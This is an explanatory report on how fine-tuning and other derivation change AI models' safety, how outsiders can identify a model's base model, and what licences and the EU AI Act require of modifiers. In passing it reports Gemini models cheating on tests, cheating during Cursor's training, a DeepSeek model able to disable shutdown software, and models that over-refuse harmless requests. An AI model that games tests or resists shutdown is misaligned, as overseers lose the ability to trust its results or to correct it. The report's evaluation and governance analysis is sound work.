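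Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from an earlier generation, cheated in 62.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were close together, at 0.8% and 1.1%.

The results don't show that fine-tuning caused the differences in cheating rates among the Gemini models, because the models may not share a base and probably differ in size and in much of their training. The results do show that testing one of a company's models isn't enough to establish how the others behave. Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen share a generation number, but one cheated more than twice as often as the other.

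### When a derived model is safer

Further training can also make a model safer than its base. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) describes a medical model trained for safety and ethics as well as medical skill. Under attack, it behaved unsafely about 3–5% less than its base model. The gain is small, and random variation between training runs could explain some of it, but it is in the opposite direction from UltraMedical's result.

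Developers may be able to make fine-tuned models safer without giving up performance. In the *SafeGene* experiments, adding a separate safety adapter to the fine-tuned models substantially reduced successful attacks, while average accuracy on the tasks stayed almost the same (90.12% with the adapter and 90.06% without). For harmless fine-tuning, *Lost in Refusal* suggests the simpler measure of mixing a few dozen of the base model's own refusals into the training data, with several copies of each.

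In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control*, Nakao and Takemoto (2026) gave models controlling a simulated hospital robot 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. Fourteen of the models were medical fine-tunes, which the researchers compared with their general-purpose counterparts. Overall, medical training did not significantly improve safety.

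Nakao and Takemoto tested a robot's actions, while Li and colleagues tested written answers. A model could stop refusing dangerous questions without becoming more likely to push a patient out of bed, so a Δ measured on one kind of test may not hold for another. A developer can't show that its training was harmless by repeating only the most convenient safety test.

Concordia AI found the August version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro (0813) substantially safer than the April version (0424). The names suggest that DeepSeek gave the same model more training, though it may have changed more than that. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese safety group had found DeepSeek's latest model better controlled than earlier versions, but still able to disable software meant to shut it down. A company that had built on the April weights would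 have kept the older behaviour when DeepSeek released the safer August version.

A model can appear safer after further training just because it refuses more requests, including harmless ones. For example, a medical model that refuses every question about drug doses will do very well on a test of dangerous ones. To check for this, Nakao and Takemoto rewrote each harmful instruction as a harmless one and tested whether the models carried it out. Any claim that a derivative model is safer than its base needs a similar check.

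### Which tests to repeat

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a model's safety results should apply to one release only, and that anyone who fine-tunes or redistributes the model should have to update or replace them with new evaluations. This rule is too strict for someone who only uploads an identical copy, since the same weights will give the same results in the same set-up. It is a sensible default when the weights have changed, although not every change puts every result in doubt.

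| What changed | Tests to repeat | What may still rest on the base's results |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the weights, but a new host or new filters | Refusals and resistance to attack, with and without the filters | Tests of what the unfiltered model knows and does |
| Compression | A sample of each test, compared with the original model's answers | The rest, if the sample agrees |
| Fine-tuning on harmless general tasks | Refusals in every language the product serves; harmless requests, to catch needless refusals | Tests of dangerous knowledge |
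| Training in a specialist field | The same, plus dangerous requests within that field | Tests of dangerous knowledge in unrelated fields |
| Reinforcement learning for work as an agent | Refusals, cheating, actions without permission and resistance to shutdown | Tests of dangerous knowledge in unrelated fields |
| Merging, distillation or new safety training | All of them | Known flaws, as a list of things to check |

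The rows on refusals, languages and specialist fields have direct experimental support. The row on agents has less support, mainly Cursor's account of cheating during training and the wide spread in Gray Swan's results. The entries on compression and dangerous knowledge are judgements. Fine-tuning that teaches a model nothing new about biology is unlikely to make it more expert in the subject, but it can make existing knowledge easier to extract, as it did with the memorised books. A developer whose base model came close to a danger threshold should repeat the dangerous-knowledge tests as well.

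It is safer to assume that a failed test result still holds after further training than to assume that a passed one does. If Kimi K2.5 had a known weakness, Cursor could reasonably assume that Composer 2 had it too until a test showed otherwise. If that assumption were wrong, Cursor would have run one extra test or added an unnecessary filter. Wrongly assuming that a safeguard survived could leave customers with a product that nobody has checked.

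Products that change as often as Composer need a lighter version of the rule. Their makers could run a short, fixed set of safety tests on every version, and the full set at intervals or after a change in the kind of training. They should compare each new version's results on the short set with those of the last fully tested version. If Cursor compared each version only with the previous day's, a loss of half a point a day would look like noise each time but add up to 15 points in a month.

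## Checking a claimed base model from outside

Choosing which tests to repeat requires knowing the base model. If Cursor had claimed that Composer 2 started from DeepSeek V3.2, customers would have looked up the wrong licence and list of known flaws. A disclosure rule is weak if nobody can detect a false or missing statement. What outsiders can detect depends on whether they can see the product's weights or only its network traffic and answers.

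### Identifiers and tokenizers

Sometimes a developer leaves the base model's name in the product, as Cursor did with Composer 2. This is strong evidence, because engineers have little reason to label their model with the name of a rival's model they didn't use. But the label doesn't show how the developer changed the base, and a missing label isn't evidence either way, since a developer can rename a model in seconds.

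The tokenizer, the table for splitting text into tokens, is harder to replace. The model has learned a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry in the table, so a developer who changes the table has to retrain at least some of the embeddings. Many services report how many tokens each request contained, so a tester can compare two tokenizers without seeing either.

Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, sent the same 30 texts to pairs of services and subtracted one service's token count for each text from the other's. Two services with the same tokenizer may differ by a fixed amount if one adds a longer hidden instruction to each request. For example, if one counts 12, 20 and 31 tokens for three texts and the other counts 15, 23 and 34, the difference is 3 every time. Chen's score is the share of texts that show the most common difference, so this pair would score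 1.

A threshold of 0.725 perfectly separated related from unrelated models in Chen's first 12 pairs. Of 12 new pairs, only six gave usable data, mainly because services limited the number of requests or left out the counts. The test got both unrelated pairs right but recognised only two of the four related ones. Two models from DeepSeek's V4 family scored 0.43.

A matching tokenizer doesn't prove that two models share weights. A company can adopt another's tokenizer and train a new model from scratch, and a dishonest reseller can falsify the token counts it reports. Tokenizer evidence is mainly useful for deciding which base models to test more thoroughly.

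### Tests that use only a model's answers

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that needs nothing but answers. The tester prepares a few thousand short random prompts and avoids those with an obvious continuation. "To be or not to" is useless, for example, because nearly every model will continue with "be". For each prompt, the tester records the next token from the product, from the suspected base and from several *control models*, which are similar to the suspected base but unrelated to the product. The agreement between two models is

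μ = (prompts on which both give the same token) / (all prompts)

No fixed value of μ proves descent, because models trained on similar text often agree. The controls show how much agreement to expect from unrelated models.

Suppose a coding product agrees with Kimi K2.5 on 520 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 400. A z-test divides the gap between the two rates by the gap that chance would typically produce:

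*z* = (0.52 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.46 × 0.54 / 1,000) ≈ 5.4

Here 0.46 is the average of the two rates. If there were no real difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in ten million tests. If the product had agreed with Kimi K2.5 on only 430 prompts, *z* would be about 1.4. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time, so the tester couldn't draw a conclusion.

The suspected base has to beat every control in this way. Each comparison gives a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least that large if there were no real difference. More comparisons make a fluke more likely, so the test sets stricter limits. With ten controls, the smallest p-value must be no more than 0.05/10, the next no more than 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

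Nikolić and colleagues tried this on two collections of popular models from Hugging Face. In the table, precision is the share of the test's positive findings that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models whose parent it identified.

| Prompts | Precision, models of 1–4 billion weights | Recall | Precision, models under 1 billion weights | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
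| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

With 3,000 prompts, precision was 90–95% and recall 80–90%. Using more prompts improved recall but slightly reduced precision, because the test also detected weaker resemblances unrelated to descent. The choice of controls mattered much more than the number of prompts. With only four randomly chosen controls for the smaller models, precision fell below 10%. The smaller models included medical and coding models, and a general model is a poor guide to how often two unrelated coding models agree.

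These figures would probably look worse in a real investigation. In the collection of smaller models, 383 of 531 were derived from others. A regulator might instead test 1,000 products whose makers say they trained from scratch, with only 20 of those claims being false. A test that catches 85% of false claims and wrongly flags 1% of true ones would then flag 17 false claims and about 10 true ones. A positive result would justify asking for more evidence, but not imposing a fine.

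A product may also have several ancestors. Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, start with a list of candidates and test whether the one closest to the product is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they move it to the set of likely ancestors and test the remaining candidates, stopping when none passes. With two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96% of the time and had an average of 2.1 members. The method's mathematical guarantee limits how often it misses an ancestor, but not how often it includes an unrelated model, the error an accused company would care about.

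*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) showed that even one-word answers carry information about a model's identity. Bruckner asked 165 commercially hosted models for answers such as a random number, a colour or a coin flip, in four languages and usually 30 times each. The answers were far from random. For example, Qwen3-Max chose 42 every time it was asked in English for a number between 1 and 100. Bruckner then measured the distance between two models' answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

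This test is fairly good at checking whether two sets of answers come from the same model. With the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, it rejects 7.3% of true matches and accepts 7.3% of false ones. Identifying a model's family is harder. The nearest other model came from the right family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, was 0.141 away from an open-weight Qwen3 model. The median distance was 0.140 between two samples from the same model and 0.463 between different models. Bruckner presents this as a statistical finding, not an accusation, and did not notify companies before publishing. The answers can't show whether Palmyra X5 has Qwen's weights, learned from Qwen's outputs or resembles it for another reason. Bruckner also found a case where the comparison clearly pointed to the wrong base,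 an Nvidia model openly derived from Llama 3.3 that came out closer to Qwen models than to any Llama.

### Tests that compare weights

Someone who has both models' weights can get much stronger evidence. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tests the null hypothesis that the two models are independent, meaning that each began training from its own randomly initialized weights. Two models trained on the same data still count as independent, as does a model distilled from another's outputs, so the test fits the definition of a derived model as one that inherits weights.

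The test relies on the units in a layer of a neural network having no natural order. A tester can shuffle them, together with their connections, without changing the model's behavior. If two models are unrelated, the 500th unit in one should resemble the 500th unit in the other only by chance, so shuffling shouldn't make the models systematically more or less alike. If one model is a fine-tune of the other, its units are still in the inherited order, and shuffling destroys the resemblance.

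The tester first chooses a statistic, which can be any measure of similarity between the two sets of weights, and calculates its value *S* for the original models. The tester then shuffles one model *T* times at random and recalculates the similarity each time. If *k* of the shuffled copies score at least as high as *S*, the p-value is

*p* = (1 + *k*) / (1 + *T*)

The 1 in the numerator and denominator stands for the original arrangement. Under the null hypothesis, it is another random arrangement, equally likely to rank anywhere among the rest.

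The original and 999 permutations make 1,000 arrangements. If no shuffled copy scores as high as the original, *p* is 1/1,000, or 0.001, so two unrelated models would produce this result once in a thousand tests. If 49 copies score at least as high, *p* is 50/1,000, or 0.05. If 499 do, *p* is 0.5 and there is no sign of a connection. With *T* permutations, the p-value can't be lower than 1/(1 + *T*), however similar the models are. Zhu and colleagues used 99 permutations to save computing time, so their lowest possible value with this method was 0.01.

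They also devised faster versions that calculate much smaller p-values without repeated shuffling. On 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, which form 210 pairs, the tests correctly separated all 69 related pairs from the others. One related model, Llemma, had received 750 billion tokens of further training after Llama 2. Comparing the models' next-token predictions was much less reliable. Code Llama is built on Llama 2, but its predictions were less similar to Llama 2's than those of some unrelated models.

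To check whether shared data could cause a false alarm, the team trained two more models on the same data from different random starting points. None of the tests linked them convincingly.

A developer could defeat the basic permutation test by shuffling its model's units before release, so Zhu and colleagues built another version that pairs up the two models' units by how they respond to text. It does this separately for two sets of weights in the same layer, then checks whether the pairings agree. This version doesn't give exact p-values, but it still worked after the team retrained individual layers from scratch. It can also find individual layers that two models share, which would help if a company had borrowed only one component.

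Changing the tokenizer doesn't reliably hide a base model either. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, compare the embeddings of tokens that appear in both models' tables. They find the rotation that best aligns the two sets of embeddings, then measure how close it is to a simple reordering of the *n* numbers in each embedding. If *c* is that closeness, with a maximum of *n*, the p-value is approximately bounded by

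ln *p* ≤ ln(*n*!) − *c*²/2

where *n*! is the number of possible reorderings. To test the method, they discarded the embeddings of a small Qwen model and continued training it with a different tokenizer. Each embedding had 896 numbers, so ln(*n*!) was about 5,200 and *c* had to exceed about 102 to provide any evidence at all. After 1.64 billion tokens it was only 94.5. After 3.28 billion it had reached 179.6, which gives a p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. The new embeddings had come to fit the inherited weights around them.

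A p-value this small practically rules out coincidence, but it doesn't show which model came first. Two models fine-tuned from the same base would also be related, and Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that their method can't yet reconstruct a family tree. Investigators would need release dates or training records to work out who copied whom.

### Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen

Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a 72-billion-parameter model, on 30 June 2025. On 4 July, a group calling itself HonestAGI posted a paper that accused Huawei of building the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) alleged that Huawei had expanded Qwen's model into a larger mixture-of-experts model and trained it further.

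They looked at the four tables of weights in each layer's attention, the part of the layer that relates tokens to one another. For each kind of table, they calculated the spread of the weights in every layer, which gave a curve from the first layer to the last. They then measured how closely the two models' curves matched. The average correlation between Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B was 0.927, while most pairs in a comparison of 12 models fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

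Each curve has only one value per layer, so the comparison rests on far fewer numbers than the permutation test. Correlations between different Qwen models also ranged from 0.4 to 0.9, so similar training methods might produce a close match without any copying. However, Zhang and Goldstein found that the method gave the right answer 99.6% of the time on a benchmark of known relationships. The accusation was about an enlarged model, and that benchmark doesn't include any. Yoon and colleagues did show that the curves stayed similar in one documented case where Qwen's developers had enlarged a model in this way.

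The accusers also found the notice "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group" in Huawei's published code, according to zhangxinyue (2025) in the Chinese outlet TMTPost. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used some of Qwen's code, but a company can reuse code and still train its own weights.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the accusation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). It also said its team had followed the relevant standards when drawing on other open-source work for the code (Yicai Global, *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*). HonestAGI's analysis was then deleted from GitHub, but The Decoder found an archived copy.

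Despite the denial, a version of Zhang and Goldstein's paper dated February 2026 still listed Pangu Pro MoE under "models of unclear origin". Both models' weights are public, so anyone can repeat the comparison, but only Huawei has the records of how training began.

### Upstage's Solar Open and Zhipu's GLM

The Korean company Upstage presented Solar Open 100B as a model trained from scratch for the South Korean government's AI contest. On 1 January 2026, Ko Seok-hyeon, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed it was a fine-tuned copy of GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Venture Square's *Upstage's AI plagiarism controversy ends* reports that Ko cited a cosine similarity of 96.8% between the two models' LayerNorm weights, which scale the signals passing through each layer.

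The number sounds damning but is close to what two unrelated models might produce. LayerNorm weights are mostly positive. Take two unrelated lists of numbers that average 1 and typically differ from it by 0.2. Their cosine similarity will be about

1 / (1 + 0.2²) ≈ 0.96

even though the ups and downs in one list have nothing to do with those in the other. A permutation test would have exposed the problem, because shuffling one of the lists would leave the similarity at about 0.96. Most other weights are scattered around zero, so unrelated lists of them have a similarity close to 0. That is why the 99.51% match between Naver's image encoder and Qwen's was strong evidence, while 96.8% for Solar Open was not.

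Upstage responded the next day with a public briefing for about 70 people from industry and government, which it also streamed online. According to Digital Today, chief executive Kim Sung-hoon showed training logs and *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved during training. He called the similarity a statistical illusion. He also argued that a company training a model from scratch may borrow design ideas and code style from another model, but not its trained weights.

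Sionic AI then published *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which acknowledges that LayerNorm weights inflate cosine similarity and that the figure means little unless it is compared with those for other pairs of models. The dispute ended within about two days, and the science minister thanked both chief executives, according to the Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Venture Square reports that people in the industry called for a permanent verification system. Upstage could answer the accusation quickly because it had kept its training records and was willing to show them.

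### What outside tests can't settle

Heavy further training weakens the evidence from some tests more than others. It can change a model's answers enough to hide its family, as with Nvidia's Llama derivative, while the weights still show a clear connection. Closed products are therefore harder to check. Outsiders can test the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, but not those of Composer 2, which Cursor hasn't released.

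Distillation causes the opposite problem. Comparing the weights of Inkling and Kimi K2.5 should show no link, but comparing their answers might still show a resemblance. The tester couldn't easily tell whether Kimi was Inkling's base model, its teacher or just a model trained on similar data.

A test can also identify the right family but the wrong model. *TokenPrint* (2026) ranked 33 candidate bases for each of five distilled R1 models whose bases DeepSeek has published. The true base ranked first for one model and second for the other four, always behind a close relative, such as a version of the same base trained to follow instructions. A disclosure rule that requires the exact version is therefore harder to enforce than one that requires only the family.

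All these tests need a list of candidate base models. If a company builds on a model that its developer has never released, outsiders have nothing to compare the product with. They can show that the product doesn't resemble any model on their list, but not that its maker trained it from scratch.

### What an auditor with confidential access could settle

An auditor could run weight tests on a closed product inside the company's own systems and publish only the result. For Composer 2, this would have confirmed the link to Kimi K2.5 without anyone intercepting network traffic, while keeping Cursor's weights private.

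Training records could provide evidence that weights can't. The first entries in a training log should show whether a model started from random weights. A new model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens guesses almost at random, so its average prediction error, or loss, should start near ln(150,000), or about 11.9. The loss starts much lower if training begins with a trained model's weights, unless the developer has also replaced the tokenizer or made some other drastic change. The files used for training could reveal distillation, and payments to other AI companies might show where the text came from.

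A company could still forge a log or withhold part of its records. An auditor could make this harder by taking one checkpoint, rerunning a short stretch of training with the recorded data and settings, and checking whether the result closely matches the next checkpoint. Small differences are normal because large training runs are hard to reproduce exactly. Rerunning a short stretch would take much less computation than repeating the whole run.

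The auditor would also have to check that customers get the model it examined. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of hosts that claimed to serve the same model, and in ten pairs the answers differed as much as those of some unrelated models. Such differences can have innocent explanations, such as compression to save memory. But an auditor could detect a swapped model by putting the same one-word questions to the examined copy and the public service. A useful check would take about 240 questions to the service and cost a few cents at most.

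## What licences and laws already require

Outsiders can catch a false claim about a base model only if the company makes a claim at all. Some companies already have to name their base model or document their training, under either the licence on the weights or a law. A licence sets an upstream developer's conditions for using its model, so it binds only the people who use that model. A law can apply to everyone who sells in a market, though laws on AI models often apply only above a certain size or amount of computing.

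### Kimi K2.5's naming clause

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence. The standard version lets anyone use, change and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice in copies. Moonshot added one condition. A company must prominently display "Kimi K2.5" on the user interface of any commercial product that uses the model, or any derivative work of it, and has more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for the earlier Kimi K2, differs only in the name to display.

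Passing either threshold triggers the clause. Cursor announced in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion, or about $83 million a month, which is more than four times the limit. The limit applies to the revenue of the product that uses the model, not just the revenue from the model. The editor's revenue seems the natural figure to use because Cursor sells Composer as part of the editor, though Cursor might argue that the relevant product is Composer 2 alone.

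The clause also requires the name to appear in the user interface. Cursor named Kimi K2.5 in the launch post for Composer 2.5, but a blog post isn't a user interface. If the clause applied to that product, the name had to appear where customers would see it while working, such as the menu where they choose a model. The clause doesn't require Cursor to disclose what it changed or how it tested the result.

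### Access through a licensed host

On the public licence alone, Cursor should have displayed the model's name. Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, but the licence has no exception for access through a host. It grants permission to any person "obtaining a copy" of the software, and Cursor must have held the weights at some point, since it calculated the changes that Fireworks's machines applied after each training step. However, Moonshot owns whatever rights exist in the model and can offer it to particular companies on other terms. A private agreement with Fireworks or Cursor could have waived the display requirement, perhaps in return for payment. Cursor's access through Fireworks was part of an "authorized commercial partnership", according to the Moonshot statement that Willison reproduces. The phrase suggests that some agreement existed but doesn't reveal its terms.

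Hosts can also add their own conditions, so a downstream developer's duties can depend on which host it chose, even when the weights are identical. According to Nvidia's documentation, its trial service for Kimi K2.5 applies Nvidia's trial terms and Nvidia's model licence, and lists the modified MIT licence as additional information. Databricks, which sells data and AI services, forbids customers to remove or obscure notices and attribution in the Kimi models it hosts, or to use the models or their outputs to build anything that competes with Kimi.

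Moonshot's next licence deals with hosts explicitly. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the download page for the model that Harvey used for Tenet, keeps both thresholds for displaying the name but exempts any use through Moonshot's official products or "certified inference partners". Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, noted on release day that the marketplace OpenRouter already offered the model from seven providers. The licence doesn't define "certified inference partners" or list them, so a customer can't tell from it which of the seven Moonshot had certified. If Harvey reached Kimi K3 through a certified partner, it can leave the name off its product however large its revenue.

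The Kimi K3 licence also has a new condition for companies that sell access to the model itself. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. The display requirement applies the same figure to a single month, so a host reaches this threshold with a twelfth of the revenue. The condition does not seem to cover products that confine the model to particular features, as Cursor and Harvey do.

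Even a clear naming clause depends on the upstream developer being willing to enforce it. Cursor's customers aren't parties to Moonshot's licence and probably couldn't demand that Cursor comply. Moonshot publicly congratulated Cursor, so it evidently didn't want a dispute. A court might also have to decide whether copyright protects weights at all, since they are set by an algorithm rather than a human author. If copyright doesn't protect them, Moonshot would have to rely on the licence as a contract.

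### Llama, MIT and Apache

Meta's naming terms are stricter and apply to companies of any size. The licence in Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025) requires anyone who makes available a product containing Llama 4 or a derivative of it to prominently display "Built with Llama" on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation. A company that uses Llama to create or improve another model, and then makes that model available, must also begin the model's name with "Llama". Had Cursor built on Llama 4, it would have needed a name such as "Llama Composer 2", and Fynn could have identified the base model without intercepting any traffic.

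The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's outputs, so Meta's licence comes close to the broadest definition of derivation, in which training on another model's text is enough. Thinking Machines Lab used text from Kimi K2.5 to train Inkling. If it had used text from Llama 4 instead, it would have had to put "Llama" at the start of Inkling's name. Kimi K2.5's clause covers the software and derivative works, so it probably doesn't cover text that the model writes.

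Developers don't always follow the rule exactly. Llama 3.1 has the same rule, and among the medical test results discussed earlier, Llama3.1-Aloe-Beta-8B complies, but FuseChat-Llama-3.1-8B-SFT has "Llama" in the middle of its name. This does little harm because readers can still identify the base. A bigger weakness is that the rule requires only the word "Llama", without a version number, although the versions differ in their weights and safety results.

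Llama 4's licence also has a size threshold, but it applies to permission to use the model rather than to naming it. A company that had more than 700 million monthly active users when Meta released the model needs a separate licence, which Meta may refuse.

The plain MIT licence, which DeepSeek (2023) uses for its R1 model, requires only that the copyright and permission notices accompany all copies or substantial portions of the software. Anyone who fine-tunes R1 and posts the new weights must therefore include the notice, which names DeepSeek. If they instead sell access over the internet, customers receive no copy of the model, so the seller doesn't have to show them the notice. DeepSeek V3.2, which Cursor considered as a base, also has an MIT licence, so Cursor could have built Composer 2 on it without mentioning DeepSeek.

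The Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License, Version 2.0* (2004) requires more, but again only from people who distribute copies. They must include the licence, keep existing copyright and attribution notices, and put a prominent notice in any file they modified. None of these licences comes closer to requiring a change record, but a notice reading "modified by Example Ltd" would be enough, even if it didn't describe what the company did. The licence doesn't permit use of the original developer's trade names except to describe where the work came from. That exception means a company can't cite trademark concerns as a reason to keep its base model secret.

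Alibaba uses Apache 2.0 for many of its Qwen models, including Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026. Most of the new derived models that Lambert and Brand counted were built on Qwen, so developers often use a base model whose licence doesn't require hosted products to disclose it. Alibaba wrote its own licence for the largest model in the August release. eWeek reported that month that this licence requires businesses selling model access or an "AI work assistant" to get a separate agreement once their revenue passes $50 million in any 12 months.

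Moonshot and Alibaba now require large businesses to pay for their biggest models under private agreements. As a result, fewer companies may publicly name the model they built on, because they can negotiate attribution along with the other terms.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts its documentation duties on the *provider* of a *general-purpose AI model*. A provider develops such a model, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The provider can be based anywhere, and offering the model through an app counts as putting it on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. In exceptional cases, a model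 that meets these criteria may still fall outside the definition because it lacks significant generality.

The Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the result. In its guidelines of July 2025, European Commission (2025) answers that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the most capable models pose). As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing power. If *B* is the compute that went into the original model and *A* is what the modifier added, the modifier becomes a provider when

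*A* > *B* / 3

This is the same as saying that the original accounts for less than three quarters of the total.

The Commission chose a ratio because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. Under a fixed threshold, the same added data could put a large model over the limit but not a small one. With a ratio, the model's size roughly cancels out, and the result depends on how much data is added relative to the original training data. For example, if a base model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, continued pretraining would pass the threshold after about 5 trillion more, whether the model has 8 billion weights or 800 billion.

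The threshold is far beyond ordinary fine-tuning. Humain reported adding more than a trillion tokens of Arabic to MiniMax-M3, which is an unusually large amount. If MiniMax had trained the model on 15 trillion tokens and Humain stopped soon after its first trillion, Humain would still be well short of the threshold. A typical medical fine-tune uses a tiny fraction of what Humain added. The UltraMedical model, which gave far more unsafe answers than Meta's own Llama model, would not come near the threshold.

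The Commission reasons partly that an upstream developer can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the one-third threshold will change systemic risk. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that it often can't foresee the effects of much smaller modifications either, at least on refusals. The guidelines call the ratio only an "indicative criterion", so the Commission could in principle treat a drastic modification that uses little compute as a significant change. This seems unlikely, because its FAQ describes the one-third test as the specific circumstance in which a modifier becomes a provider.

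A modifier that can't find out or estimate *B* must instead use one third of a fixed threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations if the original is a model with systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10²² if it isn't. These fallbacks will usually be stricter than one third of *B*. If the base took 6 × 10²⁴ operations, one third of *B* is 2 × 10²⁴, but the fallback for a model without systemic risk is about 60 times lower. An upstream developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore bring its customers under rules they would otherwise avoid. A customer could prevent this by estimating *B* from the number of weights and training tokens, if those are public.

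The rule applies only to downstream companies. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that fine-tuning by the original provider is part of the same model's life and never creates a new model. This may be why SpaceXAI updated its existing EU form for Grok 4.5 to cover Grok 4.6. The provider must update its documentation to record the change, but it doesn't need to create a new file for a product with a new name.

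When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's service, it can be unclear which of them counts as the modifier. The Commission would decide case by case, and regards control of the weights as an important factor. A firm that uploads examples to OpenAI's fine-tuning service never holds the weights, so it can reasonably argue that it isn't the modifier.

The upstream developer can also shift its duties by clearly excluding the EU market. If a downstream company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU anyway, that company becomes the model's provider, even if it has not changed the model, and would have to document training it did not carry out.

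### The one-third rule and Composer 2

Composer 2 illustrates the rule, although only the Commission or a court could decide how the rule applies to it. Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery* reports Lee Robinson's estimate that the Kimi base accounted for roughly a quarter of the compute. The ratio of Cursor's added compute (*A*) to the base's (*B*) is therefore about 3, or about nine times the threshold of one third. For Composer 2.5 the ratio is about 5.7, or about 17 times the threshold.

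Such figures can vary considerably with what is counted as compute, but Composer 2 would fall below the threshold only if less than a ninth of the compute that Cursor counted qualified under the Commission's method. Cursor's best objection would probably be that Composer 2 isn't a general-purpose model, since Cursor trained it for programming. But Composer 2 started with everything Kimi K2.5 had learned from general text and images, so this would be hard to argue unless Cursor could show that its training had removed most of those abilities.

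When the Commission published the guidelines, it wrote that few modifications might meet the criterion yet, but that the number could grow. Composer 2 came out eight months later. Robinson cited the three-to-one ratio to show how different the product was from Kimi, and that ratio would also make Cursor a provider under EU law.

### What the modifier must document, and for whom

A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its own modification. It owes different information to regulators, business customers and the public.

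The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation on the training process, testing and evaluation results, and national authorities can obtain it through the Office. For Composer 2, this would be a fairly complete change record, including the total compute and the data that Cursor's technical report left out, but customers and competitors would not see it.

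Companies that build the model into their own AI systems must receive a separate set of documents without having to ask. The documents cover the model's intended tasks, its technical requirements, and the type and origin of its training data. A law firm that builds a contract-checking tool on a fine-tuned model would be entitled to them, but a programmer who only uses Composer 2 inside Cursor would not.

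The provider must publish a summary of the content used for training, again limited to the data used in the modification. The summary form has a field for model dependencies, where SpaceXAI stated that it had fine-tuned Grok 4.6 from Grok 4.5. If Cursor counts as the provider of Composer 2, it would name Kimi K2.5 in the same field. The summary is therefore the only EU document that would reliably make a base model's name public. The provider must also have a policy for complying with copyright law.

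Providers that release their weights under a free and open-source licence don't have to prepare the documents for authorities and business customers, unless the model has systemic risk. They still need the public summary and the copyright policy. Cursor couldn't use this exemption for Composer 2, because it hasn't released the weights. Moonshot might be able to use it for Kimi K2.5 if the Commission accepted the model's modified licence as free and open source. Cursor would then have no right to Moonshot's documentation and would have to rely on whatever Moonshot chose to publish.

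A company that stays below the one-third threshold has none of these obligations. It may have duties as the provider of an AI system, for example if the system makes decisions about job applicants, but those depend on what the system does, not on the model it was built from.

### The rule for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the most advanced systems if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider must also run tests that include deliberate attacks on the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. If a downstream company modifies a model with these capabilities, using more than a third of the original training compute, the Commission presumes that the modified model has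 them too. The company then has all these duties for its own model and can't rely only on the upstream developer's tests.

The 2025 draft of the guidelines also covered base models without systemic risk. A modifier of such a model could come under the stricter rules if it knew, or should have known, that the original and added compute together exceeded 10²⁵ operations, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. The final guidelines omit this from their rules for modifiers. But the Act's own threshold refers to the cumulative compute used to train a model, so a similar reading may still be possible.

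A rough estimate shows why this might matter for Composer 2. A standard rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for every active weight and token. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active weights, and Moonshot trained it on about 15 trillion tokens beyond Kimi K2:

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴

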